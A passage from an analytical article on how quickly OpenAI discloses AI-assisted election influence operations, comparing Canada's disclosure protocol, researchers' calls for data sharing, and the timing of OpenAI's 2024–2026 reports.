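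Most criticism in Canada has been that the panel stays silent too readily. Erin O'Toole, a former leader of the Conservative Party, told the inquiry that China and, to a lesser degree, Russia, India and Pakistan had interfered in the 2019 and 2021 elections. He said the interference did not meet the panel's "very high" threshold in either election. Morris Rosenberg, a former civil servant who assessed the protocol's use in 2021, found that it had worked well overall but recommended studying a lower threshold, according to infonews.ca's *Clarify when to tell Canadians of election interference, evaluation recommends*. In a transcript on openparliament.ca, a member of parliament complained that officials "had a real challenge" explaining what the threshold was.

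Other critics thought any intervention by the panel would do more harm than good, according to the Government of Canada's *Findings and recommendations*, from an earlier official assessment. It also records a proposal to replace the public servants with eminent Canadians such as former judges. The revised directive adds only one outsider, and *Ottawa’s Election Security Fix Is Too Little, Too Late*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, noted that the basic idea had stayed the same.

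Canadians disagree about the threshold for disclosure, but two features of their procedure would have helped India in May 2024. No candidate decides whether to disclose, and every party leader hears the same information before the public does.

### What outsiders can check

Earlier publication would not by itself have made OpenAI's finding easier to verify. Josh Goldstein, then a researcher at Georgetown University, and Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, discussed this problem in *Propagandists are using AI too* (MIT Technology Review, 8 June 2024). They credited OpenAI for putting an assessment of impact at the front of its report, because hype about influence operations can itself undermine trust in elections. But they argued that outsiders can learn only a limited amount from a company's description of what it has taken down, and that nobody should simply take such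 powerful companies at their word.

Goldstein and DiResta proposed that companies routinely publish such reports and share the underlying data with researchers, who could then confirm or refute the findings. Social media companies had set precedents. Before Elon Musk bought Twitter, it regularly released posts from state-linked fake accounts, and Meta gives researchers access to content from networks it has removed. Goldstein and DiResta focused on how much companies disclose and did not propose a timetable for disclosure during elections.

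The Indian case supports them. The only technical indicators OpenAI published for STOIC's operation were four web domains, none for websites focused on India. It did not list the X accounts. A researcher looking for the Indian comments had only one screenshot to start from, and could not check the 24-hour claim or count the posts. OpenAI has good reason to withhold some details, since explaining how it caught one operator could help the next. But the date of the disruption and the names of the accounts that had posted publicly would have revealed little about its methods.

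Goldstein also told GZERO Media in *Generative influence* that people should not "over-index" on OpenAI's report, because other operations might remain undiscovered.

### OpenAI's practice since then

OpenAI has taken between a few days and about four months to publish findings that touched on elections. In August 2024 it announced the Iranian case in the same week that it banned the accounts. Its October review described two networks that OpenAI had stopped months earlier. One, which OpenAI called A2Z, focused mainly on Azerbaijan but also commented on the European Parliament elections in France. The other posted about Rwanda's election.

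| Election | OpenAI acted (2024) | OpenAI published (2024) | Voting still to come at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Probably by 5 May | 30 May | 57 of 543 constituencies |
| European Parliament | June | October | None |
| Rwanda | Early July | October | None |
| United States | Mid-August | 16 August | All |

OpenAI can publish within days, as it did in the American case. Microsoft had exposed the same Iranian operation a week earlier, which gave OpenAI a head start and a reason to hurry. Four cases are too few to show a policy of favouring the company's home country, though a sceptic might see one. Disclosure in the Indian case came early compared with the European and Rwandan cases.

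OpenAI still has no published deadline for disclosing such findings. It noted in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), issued in May and updated on 20 October, that it had "regularly" published reports since February 2024, and it promised to continue. It also described its work with American election officials, and Axios reported in *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* that the company was briefing two of their national associations on cyber security. The plan includes no similar briefings for election authorities in other countries and no rule for handling findings while people are voting.

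OpenAI published some findings in smaller sets in 2026, which removes one likely cause of the delay in 2024. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covered two groups of accounts, probably from China, that posted about American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operations' own activity. The company had a commercial stake in the data centre debate, which makes its choice of what to publish, and when, harder to trust. OpenAI set no deadline for disclosure during elections in its June, August and October publications.

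Some of the newer operations reached further than STOIC's. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a supposed research institute that accounts from Russia had promoted. The operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three, one level above STOIC. In October, OpenAI reported on an Iranian operation that had placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen news outlets under the names of seven invented journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The same OpenAI report covered a Russian group that ran a think tank in Latin America, partly to influence local politics. Its employees apparently did not know who they were working for.

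The wider an operation's reach, the stronger the case for disclosing it quickly. Once it has real readers, the risk of publicizing it matters less, and an editor who has printed articles by an invented journalist needs to know at once. The earliest of the Iranian articles dates from July 2025, so some had been published for more than a year before OpenAI exposed them.

But a hasty accusation is also more dangerous when an operation involves real people. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the supposed institute, and it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. In such cases, a quick private warning to the outlets and authorities concerned is easier to justify than publicly naming people during a campaign.
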